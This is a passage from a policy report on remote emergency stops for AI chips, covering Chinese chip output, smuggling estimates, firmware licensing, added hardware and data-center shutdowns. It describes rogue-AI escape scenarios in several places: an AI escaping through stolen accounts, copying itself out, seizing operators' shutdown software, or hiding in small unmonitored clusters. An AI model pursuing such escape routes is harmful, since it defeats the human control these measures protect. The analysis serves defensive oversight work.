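These chips are often less useful than their arithmetic speed suggests. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use more domestic ones to run the finished models. Huawei compares better on memory speed, which often matters more for running models. Its Ascend 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 but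 about the same memory speed.

Chinese makers can also fill large data centers with chips that an American stop would not reach. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one in Inner Mongolia that holds Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s and will probably reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028. It has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But its current capacity is not far below the 100,000 H100s that leading American companies have typically used to train a model.

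### Limits on memory and fabrication

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead its production. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before US export controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The table shows Epoch's median estimate of where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from.

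| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

The total differs slightly from Epoch's 880,000 because of rounding. More than two-fifths of the computing power depends on foreign memory that Huawei may not be able to get again. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make around 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, although China's main memory maker, CXMT, is on course to expand its HBM production about twentyfold between the end of 2025 and 2028.

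Fabrication is the other limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Larger pieces of silicon would compensate, but they are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch thinks that in 2026 Huawei shrank the two processor pieces in each chip from about 665 to 400 square millimeters so that more of them would work, which helps explain why the new Ascend 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C.

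### Buyers and makers outside China

Few of Huawei's Ascend chips seem to have left China. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, and is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 systems of linked chips to over 370 customers, but did not name the customers.

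Companies in other countries also design accelerators, including Rebellions and FuriosaAI in South Korea and Preferred Networks in Japan. They sell far fewer chips than Huawei. They also depend on foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) such as TSMC and Samsung, which gives the US government a way to influence them.

US export rules already bind these foundries, which use American equipment and software. When a designer without US approval orders an advanced processor, the foundry must presume it is a restricted AI chip. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome this presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Washington could go further and approve only designers whose AI chips contain a stop. This would bind Korean and Japanese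 designers, and any Chinese designer who used TSMC openly, but not Huawei's production at SMIC. Designers could also evade the requirement by ordering through other companies. Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers this way in 2024, through Sophgo.

### What could bind Huawei

China's government could order Huawei to build in a stop. Huawei provides about three-quarters of Chinese-made AI compute, so the order would cover most of it, whereas a US mandate has to bind four designers to achieve similar reach at home. Huawei also plans a new generation of Ascend chips every year until at least 2028, so a stop that missed one generation could be added to the next about a year later.

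A treaty could commit both countries to such a requirement. Neither side has an obvious reason to trust a certificate, so each would want to check the other's chips. China would then have to let foreigners inspect Huawei's designs or factories.

The US government has little left to threaten Huawei with, because it already withholds the best lithography machines and foreign HBM, but it could offer access to them instead. If it allowed SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to sell HBM for Chinese chips that had an emergency stop built in, Huawei could make many more chips, and each new one would be covered. The offer would be most valuable now, while Chinese HBM is scarce, and less valuable each year as CXMT expands. But it would also defeat much of the purpose of the export controls, which Congress is moving to tighten.

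New export controls could still put some pressure on Huawei in the longer term. Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits in its Ascend chips from 2030. Epoch AI finds that current export controls don't cover most of the machines needed to align and bond the layers. The main suppliers are EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands, so the US would need help from European governments. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. By the time new controls took effect, Chinese factories might already have many of the machines they need.

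### Two national switches in one emergency

If Beijing required an emergency stop in Chinese chips and kept the keys, while Washington held the keys for American designs, the two systems would not need to be technically connected. If both were licence-based, the governments would only have to agree to stop renewing licences.

The two governments would need time to agree. If both systems used one-week licences and Beijing decided two days after Washington, the last Chinese chips would halt nine days after Washington's decision. The government that acted first would lose computing power while its rival kept running, so it might suspect the rival of exaggerating the emergency. Evidence about a rogue AI could also include secrets about the models of the country the AI came from. The governments could settle in advance what evidence each would have to show, and one-day licences would shorten the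 period in which only one side had stopped. A government could also restart its chips quickly if the other failed to follow.

Exported chips pose a harder problem. About two-thirds of the AI compute in China comes from American-designed chips. If future American chips had a stop that only Washington controlled, Washington could shut down much of China's AI industry in a trade dispute. China has no reason to accept that, and Malaysia might likewise object to Huawei Ascend chips that Beijing could shut down.

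Chips could instead answer to both governments. There are two ways to set this up:

- A chip that needs a licence from each government would halt if either refused. One government could then act alone in an emergency, but it could also shut down the other's data centers.
- A chip that accepts a licence from either government would halt only if both refused. Neither could use the stop as a weapon against the other, but either could prevent it from working.

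The second design has the best chance of working against a rogue AI that threatened both countries, because both governments would want to stop it. The design would be useless if one government thought it controlled the AI or benefited from it. Two separate national switches have the same weakness, because they also need both governments to act. The second design also removes Beijing's main reason to ban American chips.

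### Whether a stop would drive buyers away

One objection to a US mandate is that customers would buy chips without a stop instead. China's treatment of Nvidia since 2025 is the best available test of this, but an imperfect one, because the Nvidia chips had no stop.

The versions of its AI chips that Nvidia designed for China made up around 15 percent of its AI chip sales while they were legal, according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, Washington used export controls to block the latest of them, the H20, before Chinese buyers had turned away from it. The H20 still brought in $4.6 billion that spring.

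The US government allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, and pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. Within weeks, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of both the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. IFP, an American think tank, says the bans were "ostensibly" meant to promote domestic alternatives.

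The H200 followed a similar course in 2026. Washington began considering export applications case by case in January, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. By early November, some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes this to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on US technology, and notes that Chinese tech companies wanted the chips. The stored chips had about two-thirds of the computing power of all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026.

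Nvidia then paused shipments of its licensed chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced this on November 17, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of its revenue.

Industrial policy explains this record better than fear of a remote stop does. Telling Chinese companies to keep their H200s abroad helps reserve the home market for Huawei, but it doesn't protect the chips from a remote stop, which would work just as well in Malaysia as in Shanghai. Beijing also let several large internet companies obtain about 10,000 H200s each. Suspicion of a backdoor may have mattered more in 2025, when it arose just before the H20 ban, but Beijing had the same commercial motive then.

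Chinese AI developers have mostly tried to get more American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. An actual emergency stop might change some minds, since it would confirm what regulators only alleged in 2025. It would also give Beijing a much better argument for a complete ban, though Nvidia has hardly any legal sales in China left to lose.

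Export controls could also push far more demand than this in other countries away from American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 1 million H100e in foreign data centers, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for American chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the US bureau that administers export controls, says the aim is to stop customers from getting around the limits on shipments by renting chips in third countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. This gives buyers there a reason to consider buying from Huawei even though no American chip has an emergency stop yet.

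Foreign customers will have trouble finding enough Ascends. Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has, and it recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them, half of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between demand and supply in China is still widening. As long as memory limits production, each Ascend sold in Egypt leaves one fewer for Chinese customers, so new foreign customers would change who owns the chips that an emergency stop doesn't cover but would hardly increase their number.

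This protection is temporary. Higher prices give Chinese companies more money to build factories, and a US stop would give foreign governments a lasting reason to buy from them. The objection is therefore weak against a mandate that takes effect in 2027 but could be strong around 2030, when the slower schedules for developing a stop would deliver the first compliant chips.

### How far Chinese chips lower the ceiling

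A US mandate can cover at most the share of new compute that comes from makers it binds. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. If other American designers keep their present size relative to Nvidia, they and Nvidia will together sell about 140 million.

In the low case, Chinese makers have only Chinese HBM. Huawei makes 1 million H100e in 2028, and its domestic rivals get enough memory for roughly another 0.5 million. Chinese makers then provide 1 percent of new compute, less than they do today.

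Smuggling could raise Huawei's output. Epoch considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it can get domestically, and makes chips equivalent to 11 million H100s. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

The high case instead assumes that China's own memory industry expands very fast. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if China's HBM capacity grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Adding domestic rivals to the upper figure, in the same proportion as before, gives 26 million. The table also assumes that American designers sell no more in 2030 than in 2028. Its last column shows coverage once all legacy chips are gone, if 90 percent of American-designed compute and no Chinese compute has a working stop.

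| Case | US-designed (millions of H100e) | Chinese (millions of H100e) | Ceiling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2026 | 33 | 1.1 | 97% | 87% |
| Low case, 2028 | 140 | 1.5 | 99% | 89% |
| Massive smuggling of memory, 2028 | 140 | 11.5 | 92% | 83% |
| High case, 2030 | 140 | 26 | 84% | 76% |

The high case combines several generous assumptions. If American sales grew 1.5-fold a year after 2028, the Chinese share in 2030 would be 8 percent instead of 16. For Chinese output to grow this much, CXMT would have to make more memory and SMIC would have to make many more processors.

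A stop on Chinese chips with the same 90 percent compliance would raise coverage to 90 percent in every row. That adds one percentage point in the low case and 14 in the high case, so an agreement with Beijing becomes more valuable the more China's chip industry succeeds. But that success would also make Beijing less dependent on American memory, which would give it less reason to agree.

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed understates the Chinese share for some uses. Epoch estimates that even with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's by memory speed, compared with 1 percent by arithmetic speed. In the low case, Chinese makers would still add 1.5 million H100e in a single year, nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

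## Accounting for smuggled, resold and unrecorded chips

No remote stop works on a legacy chip, but its owner can still turn it off. An authority can order the owner to shut it down, or send someone to cut the power, only if it can trace the chip. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably taken about 3 percent of the world's AI compute into China, beyond the reach of US orders. These chips are already counted in the world total, but they reduce the legacy compute that US officials could shut down by ordinary means.

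### How much compute smugglers took to China

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI compute, and the top of the range is more than half. Epoch AI separately estimated how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains and how many were resold on China's gray market. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

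The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for nine-tenths of this computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100e, and Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

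A simplified version of the calculation shows where the wide range comes from. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China. Taking off a fifth for false or exaggerated allegations, as Epoch does in its central case, leaves about 150,000 H100e. The next step is to divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

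| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch's central value of 25 percent is based partly on studies of other crimes, which found detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud.

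The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Values near the middle of these ranges, 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer and repeats the calculation for 2025 with wider ranges. The result for both years is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

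Epoch AI's final figure is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Its range is narrower than that of either estimate, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Several of the same cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Other estimates are lower but compatible. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though some were probably fake. In 2023 the same researchers had forecast even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024,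 less than a tenth of their later estimate.

ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025, for a total of 452,000 (range 194,000 to 1.3 million). Its simulation gave 240,000 for 2025 before the Supermicro charges became public, so that single case raised the estimate by 30 percent. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The rough agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence, because ChinaTalk builds on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

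More cases have emerged since Epoch AI published its figures in April 2026. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of a technology company's owner. If those servers provided as much computing power per dollar as the ones in the Supermicro case, they would total about 17,000 H100e. These cases don't show whether smuggling has grown. If smuggled chips still make up 3 percent of the world's stock, they now total about 1.3 million H100e.

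### What smuggling does to each kind of stop

A smuggled chip with a licence-based stop would still halt after the authority stopped issuing licences, even if nobody knew where the chip was. Smuggling would therefore barely reduce the number of chips that a licence-based mandate reaches.

Ansari describes a narrower use, in which the authority withholds licences only from diverted chips. The authority would need to know which chip sent each request. Petrie's security blocks hold no secret that could prove a chip's identity, but Nvidia's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture that could do this.

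A command-based stop is much more vulnerable to smuggling, because an owner who broke export law to get a chip has good reason to keep it off any network the authority can use. If smugglers took 3 percent of new chips and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 23 million of the 770 million H100e sold from 2027 through 2029 would go to their customers. That would lower coverage by only two or three percentage points, but it is a large amount of compute.

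Switching off smuggled legacy chips would depend on the Chinese government. Selling them is not illegal in China, and many dealers advertise openly. In an emergency that both governments took seriously, China could therefore probably trace many of the buyers, including some the US could not find. Some of the chips may also be hard to use in large clusters. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service such clusters, though other engineers may be able to repair them.

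Chips also reach countries other than China. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

### The second-hand market

Ordinary resale, most of it legal, can also leave chips with unknown owners. Cloud companies often pass retired servers to specialist firms, which wipe and test them, then sell or scrap them. Buyers of old data-center GPUs include small hosting companies, universities and hobbyists.

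The volume of this trade is uncertain. Epoch AI's counts are based on the makers' sales and don't track chips that change hands, so they give only an upper limit on resales. All the A100s sold since 2022 together equal fewer than 300,000 H100s in computing power, under 1 percent of the stock estimated for September 2026. H100s still bring in too much rent for most owners to retire them. The market for retired chips is therefore probably small today in computing power, even if many old cards are changing hands.

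The supply of used chips could grow quickly within a few years. If first owners kept their chips for four years, the 5.3 million H100e sold in 2024 would become available in 2028, the 13 million sold in 2025 in 2029, and the 33 million sold in 2026 in 2030. If a quarter of the 2025 chips then went to unrecorded buyers, a share invented for illustration, that would be more than 3 million H100e, about five times Epoch's median estimate for smuggling.

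How widely legacy chips scatter when they are replaced depends on the hardware. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, which a small company can manage. A rack of 72 linked Blackwells draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so fewer buyers could run one. Google has kept nearly all its TPUs and can scrap them when it no longer wants them. Hopper chips such as the H100 are therefore the most likely to move from a few known operators to many unknown ones.

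Requiring the five hyperscalers to destroy retired legacy chips or record who buys them could prevent much of this, and would cover most of the world's stock. Recording would be far cheaper than destruction, because an old chip can still be worth thousands of dollars, but the records would be useful only if later owners also reported their sales.

Some owners sell or lease chips long before retiring them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had passed advanced chips on to firms in Southeast Asia. A chipmaker's record of the first buyer can therefore be out of date even for new chips.

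### Finding chips with no known owner

At the end of 2025, about 3.3 million H100e belonged to owners outside the hyperscalers and other large fleets that Epoch AI tracks. That figure probably includes most of the smuggled chips, which would make up about a fifth of it at Epoch's median estimate. Most of the rest have legal owners, and Nvidia or its distributors could probably identify many of those owners.

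A chip registry would give each chip a unique identifier and record its owners from the factory until its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. A registry can track an individual chip only as long as every owner reports each transfer. If a chip disappears, investigators can still use the registry to find the last owner who complied and start there. For legacy chips, officials would have to rebuild the early entries from sales records.

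Grunewald and Fist propose a simpler system for chips abroad. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items in a transaction involving a foreign place or company would have to tell the US government within a month. An item can be one card or a whole server, which typically contains eight GPUs, so a sale of 100 servers holding about 800 GPUs would not have to be reported. One Chinese dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The proposal would also exclude resales between American companies inside the United States.

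The US export rule of November 2026 will also create some records. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s at one site or a group of linked sites.

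Public trade records reveal smuggling routes but few of the smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. It considers both figures almost certainly too low.

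Comparing private sales records with an on-site count can reveal much more, as it did with the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips, but only if the count is reliable. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an August 2025 count that recorded 2,107 servers after the real equipment had, prosecutors allege, already gone to China. Using each chip's built-in key to verify its identity would be more reliable than counting by eye. Inspectors are also scarce. According to Grunewald and Fist, the United States had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

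Power use can reveal a cluster that appears in no record. Utilities already meter their customers, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data center. But small clusters do not stand out. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket uses. Other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can look the same as AI on a meter, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise false alarms.

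Without such a study, we can only guess roughly how small a site this method could find. With cooling and other equipment, 700 H100s draw about a megawatt, as much as about 800 American homes. Many factories and office complexes use that much. A 10-megawatt site, with 7,000 H100s, is more conspicuous, and the utility has usually had to plan for it.

| Method | Smallest cluster it could find | Main gap |
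|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | One chip | Transfers that owners don't report |
| Reports proposed by Grunewald and Fist | About 100 cards, or 800 chips in servers | Smaller transfers and US resale |
| US rule of November 2026 | About 760 H100s | Sites that don't serve Chinese companies |
| Power use | Roughly 700 to 7,000 H100s | Other large users of electricity |
| Inspection | Any size | Sites whose address nobody knows |

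These limits matter more for a rogue AI running as agents than for secret training. A training cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts and would be very hard to miss. But one megawatt of H200s can support about 1,000 agents at the rate Artificial Analysis measured.

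## Bringing chips already sold under a stop

Governments could stop most legacy chips without changing them, by ordering a few large companies to switch them off. Adding a stop to the chips would take about a year with new firmware, and at least two to four years with new hardware. Both changes would be most useful for chips with small or unknown owners, but those owners are the least likely to install them. The remaining options are to buy legacy chips or move them to sites that officials monitor.

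### New firmware

The quickest way to change a chip already in use is to replace its firmware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal form of Offline Licensing, a licence-based stop that a chip maker could send out as an update. Each licence is a small file with a regulator's signature. It names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip uses its licences as follows:

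1. When the chip starts up, the firmware looks in memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence has a higher number than any the chip has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowed cycles to a meter. If no licence passes, the chip refuses to compute and asks for one.
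4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The example licence in the design allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. An H100 running at about 1.8 billion cycles per second would use that up in a little over six days. Owners could store several licences to avoid interruptions. To prevent hoarding, the regulator could require each chip to provide signed evidence that it had used its earlier licences.

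The design needs three security features. Firmware verification makes a chip reject any firmware its maker has not signed, so an owner cannot install their own version without the licence check. Rollback protection makes the chip reject older signed versions, which also lack the check. Secure non-volatile memory keeps the record of used licences when the power is off and prevents the owner from altering it.

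The H100 appears to have all three. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the chip mentions verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has secure memory, because it must store the lowest firmware version it will accept. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on a short public document rather than a test.

The brief also doesn't show how much of that memory is free. Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If 100 bits are free and each licence permanently uses one, each licence would have to last about 22 days to cover a six-year chip life. If the chips' expiry dates were spread evenly, a regulator that stopped issuing licences would halt only about 5 percent of the chips on the first day.

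A variant avoids this problem by having the regulator sign a one-time number from the chip, as in the embedded off-switch. The chip then needs no record of old licences, so a licence could last a single day, though the owner would have to pass messages between the chip and the regulator every day.

A chip without a licence could be slowed instead of stopped. Ansari describes a design from RAND, a research organization, in which the chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a scheme in which customers buy licences to unlock processor features.

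Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support Offline Licensing within a year. The work is probably simpler than adding the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia put on some cards in 2021, because the firmware doesn't have to recognize what kind of program is running. But the estimate depends on details that chip makers keep secret, and only the maker can sign the new firmware. Nvidia has repeatedly said that nobody can disable its GPUs remotely, which implies that it has not released such an update.

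Someone with physical access to a chip and expensive equipment might defeat the check, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips could be difficult.

The larger weakness is that the approach depends on owners installing the first update. A law could require it. Failing that, Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment under export rules when the owner buys more chips. The regulator has more control over later updates. Petrie and Aarne point out that each licence can specify the oldest firmware version it will work with, so an owner who skips a later update eventually loses the use of the chip.

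Nvidia's chips provide about 65 percent of the world's AI compute. Nearly all of that comes from Hopper or newer chips, which probably have the same security features as the H100. Chips in China, whether bought legally or smuggled, account for about 5 of those 65 percentage points, and their owners would have little reason to install an American licence check. An Nvidia update could therefore reach at most about 60 percent of the world's AI compute.

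The hyperscalers own much of this. They hold 71 percent of the world's compute, of which about 24 points are chips designed by Google and Amazon and up to 6 more are AMD's. Their Nvidia chips therefore make up 41 to 47 percent of the world's compute. The hyperscalers could install the update quickly, but they could also switch off the same chips without it.

For these chips, the update would be most valuable at resale. A retired H100 with the new firmware and rollback protection would still need licences after a hyperscaler sold it to an unknown buyer. Requiring large owners to install the update before selling old chips would keep those chips within the authority's reach.

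Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could help show which owners had complied. Customers install this program on their servers, and Nvidia says the program can check daily whether each GPU has genuine, up-to-date firmware. A regulator could use the reports to confirm that a chip had the licence check. These integrity checks work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips.

Nvidia could let a later version of this read-only program install firmware or stop chips, but an owner or an AI system that had taken over the server could remove it. The program also runs on only about 100,000 chips today. If all of them were Blackwells, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e, roughly 0.5 percent of the 53 million projected for January 2027.

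### Added hardware

A separate part could hold the licence check instead. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small "guarantee processor", which checks whether a chip's use follows agreed rules, and an enclosure that protects it from tampering. They consider three ways to fit the processor to machines already in use:

- Technicians could plug it into a spare expansion slot. Each tray in Nvidia's 72-chip racks has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty.
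- They could replace the network interface controller, which carries data between a server and the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own controllers in Nvidia's racks.
- They could replace the management controller, which monitors and controls the server. In some newer servers this is a plug-in module.

The network controller is the more powerful place to enforce a stop because the data passes through it. It could block a server from connecting to others without a valid licence, which would break up a training run spread across many servers. But the 72 chips in a Blackwell rack are also linked directly to one another, so a controller that blocked only traffic between racks would leave each rack able to run models.

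The management controller is easier to replace and matters less to performance. Administrators commonly use these controllers to turn servers on and off remotely, so a version with a licence check could shut down the whole machine. But the controller sits outside the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings about what the chips were doing.

An added controller is easier to remove than a check built into the chip, which shares its silicon with the circuits that do the computing. An owner could take out the new controller and put the old one back. Petrie and Aarne would therefore put the controller and the chip in a sealed enclosure. The simpler kind shows inspectors that someone has opened it, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version for data centers could be ready in one to three years. A stronger kind would permanently disable the chip when it detected tampering,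 but it would be harder to build, and any false alarm could destroy a working chip.

How much this weakness matters depends on who is resisting. A hostile owner can send a technician to remove the part, but a rogue AI that controls only the software in a data center would have to persuade or trick someone into helping. Added hardware could therefore work well for cooperative operators who want protection against their own AI systems.

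Petrie and Aarne expect deployment within two to four years if the parts prove easy to integrate. Otherwise, chip designers would have to build the function into new products. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report containing a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. They allow two to five years to develop secure mechanisms and another one to two years to fit them to old chips, provided officials already know where the chips are.

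Installing the stop would not take many people. Nvidia had sold 9.2 million AI chips by September 2025. If each server held eight and a technician needed an hour per server, the job would take about 1.2 million hours, or some 640 person-years. Getting access to the servers would be harder, and so would finishing before the chips wore out. If the work began in January 2027 and took seven years, it would end in 2034, more than a year after the last chips sold before 2027 had gone out of use, even if they lasted six years.

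### Shutting down the building

An order to the company that runs a data center needs no change to the chips. The company would first stop the suspect customer's programs and suspend the account. If that failed, it could shut down the servers, disconnect the site from outside networks or cut the site's power. Ansari rates cloud companies' control over access as usable now and notes that they routinely suspend customers.

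With the network cut, AI agents can no longer attack outside computers or copy themselves elsewhere, but they keep running inside the building. The operator keeps the evidence and can restore service quickly. Cutting the power stops the agents too, but destroys any unsaved work. Disconnection is a sensible first step if officials are unsure what is happening, but a power cut is safer if the AI system might find another way out.

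This option could reach most AI compute because a few companies own most of it. If the five hyperscalers still own 71 percent of AI compute in January 2027, they could halt about 38 million of the 53 million H100e. CoreWeave and xAI held another 7 percent at the end of 2025. If they keep that share, orders to all seven companies would reach about 78 percent, or 41 million H100e.

These figures are approximate. Epoch AI cautions that its ownership data miss some owners and are weaker for the years before 2023. The data also cover only ownership, while an emergency order has to reach whoever controls the servers and the building. A hyperscaler may rent space in another company's data center or keep its chips in a country whose government objects to the order.

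About 12 million H100e would remain outside the seven companies, including machines that universities and businesses run on their own premises. Ansari notes that controls on cloud access do not cover privately run machines, and that customers can move to providers in countries with looser rules. A rogue AI with money and stolen accounts might do the same, so officials would need to contact the smaller cloud companies at the same time.

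Shutting down all seven companies would also be disruptive. The hyperscalers' 38 million H100e would draw roughly 35 gigawatts, assuming 0.9 kilowatts each, including cooling. Cutting that much demand at once could destabilize power grids, so operators would have to do it in stages or switch to backup generators first. Officials would also lose the AI systems they were using to find the rogue one, unless they had chosen in advance which sites to keep running.

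Companies could prepare for most of this now by agreeing with officials on how to verify an order, which sites to shut down first and who at each site can cut the power by hand. Cutting power by hand matters because a rogue AI might already control the software that operators normally use to shut down their machines.

### Buying, destroying or moving chips

Officials can shut down a building only if they know it contains AI chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would solve this problem by moving nearly all AI chips to declared sites. It would apply to any cluster with computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and their inspectors would have access to the sites.

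Owners could keep their chips. Large data centers would stay where they are and continue permitted work under monitoring. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move to secure facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests, as an example of adequate access, that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

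The plan starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find:

| Size of cluster (H100e) | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
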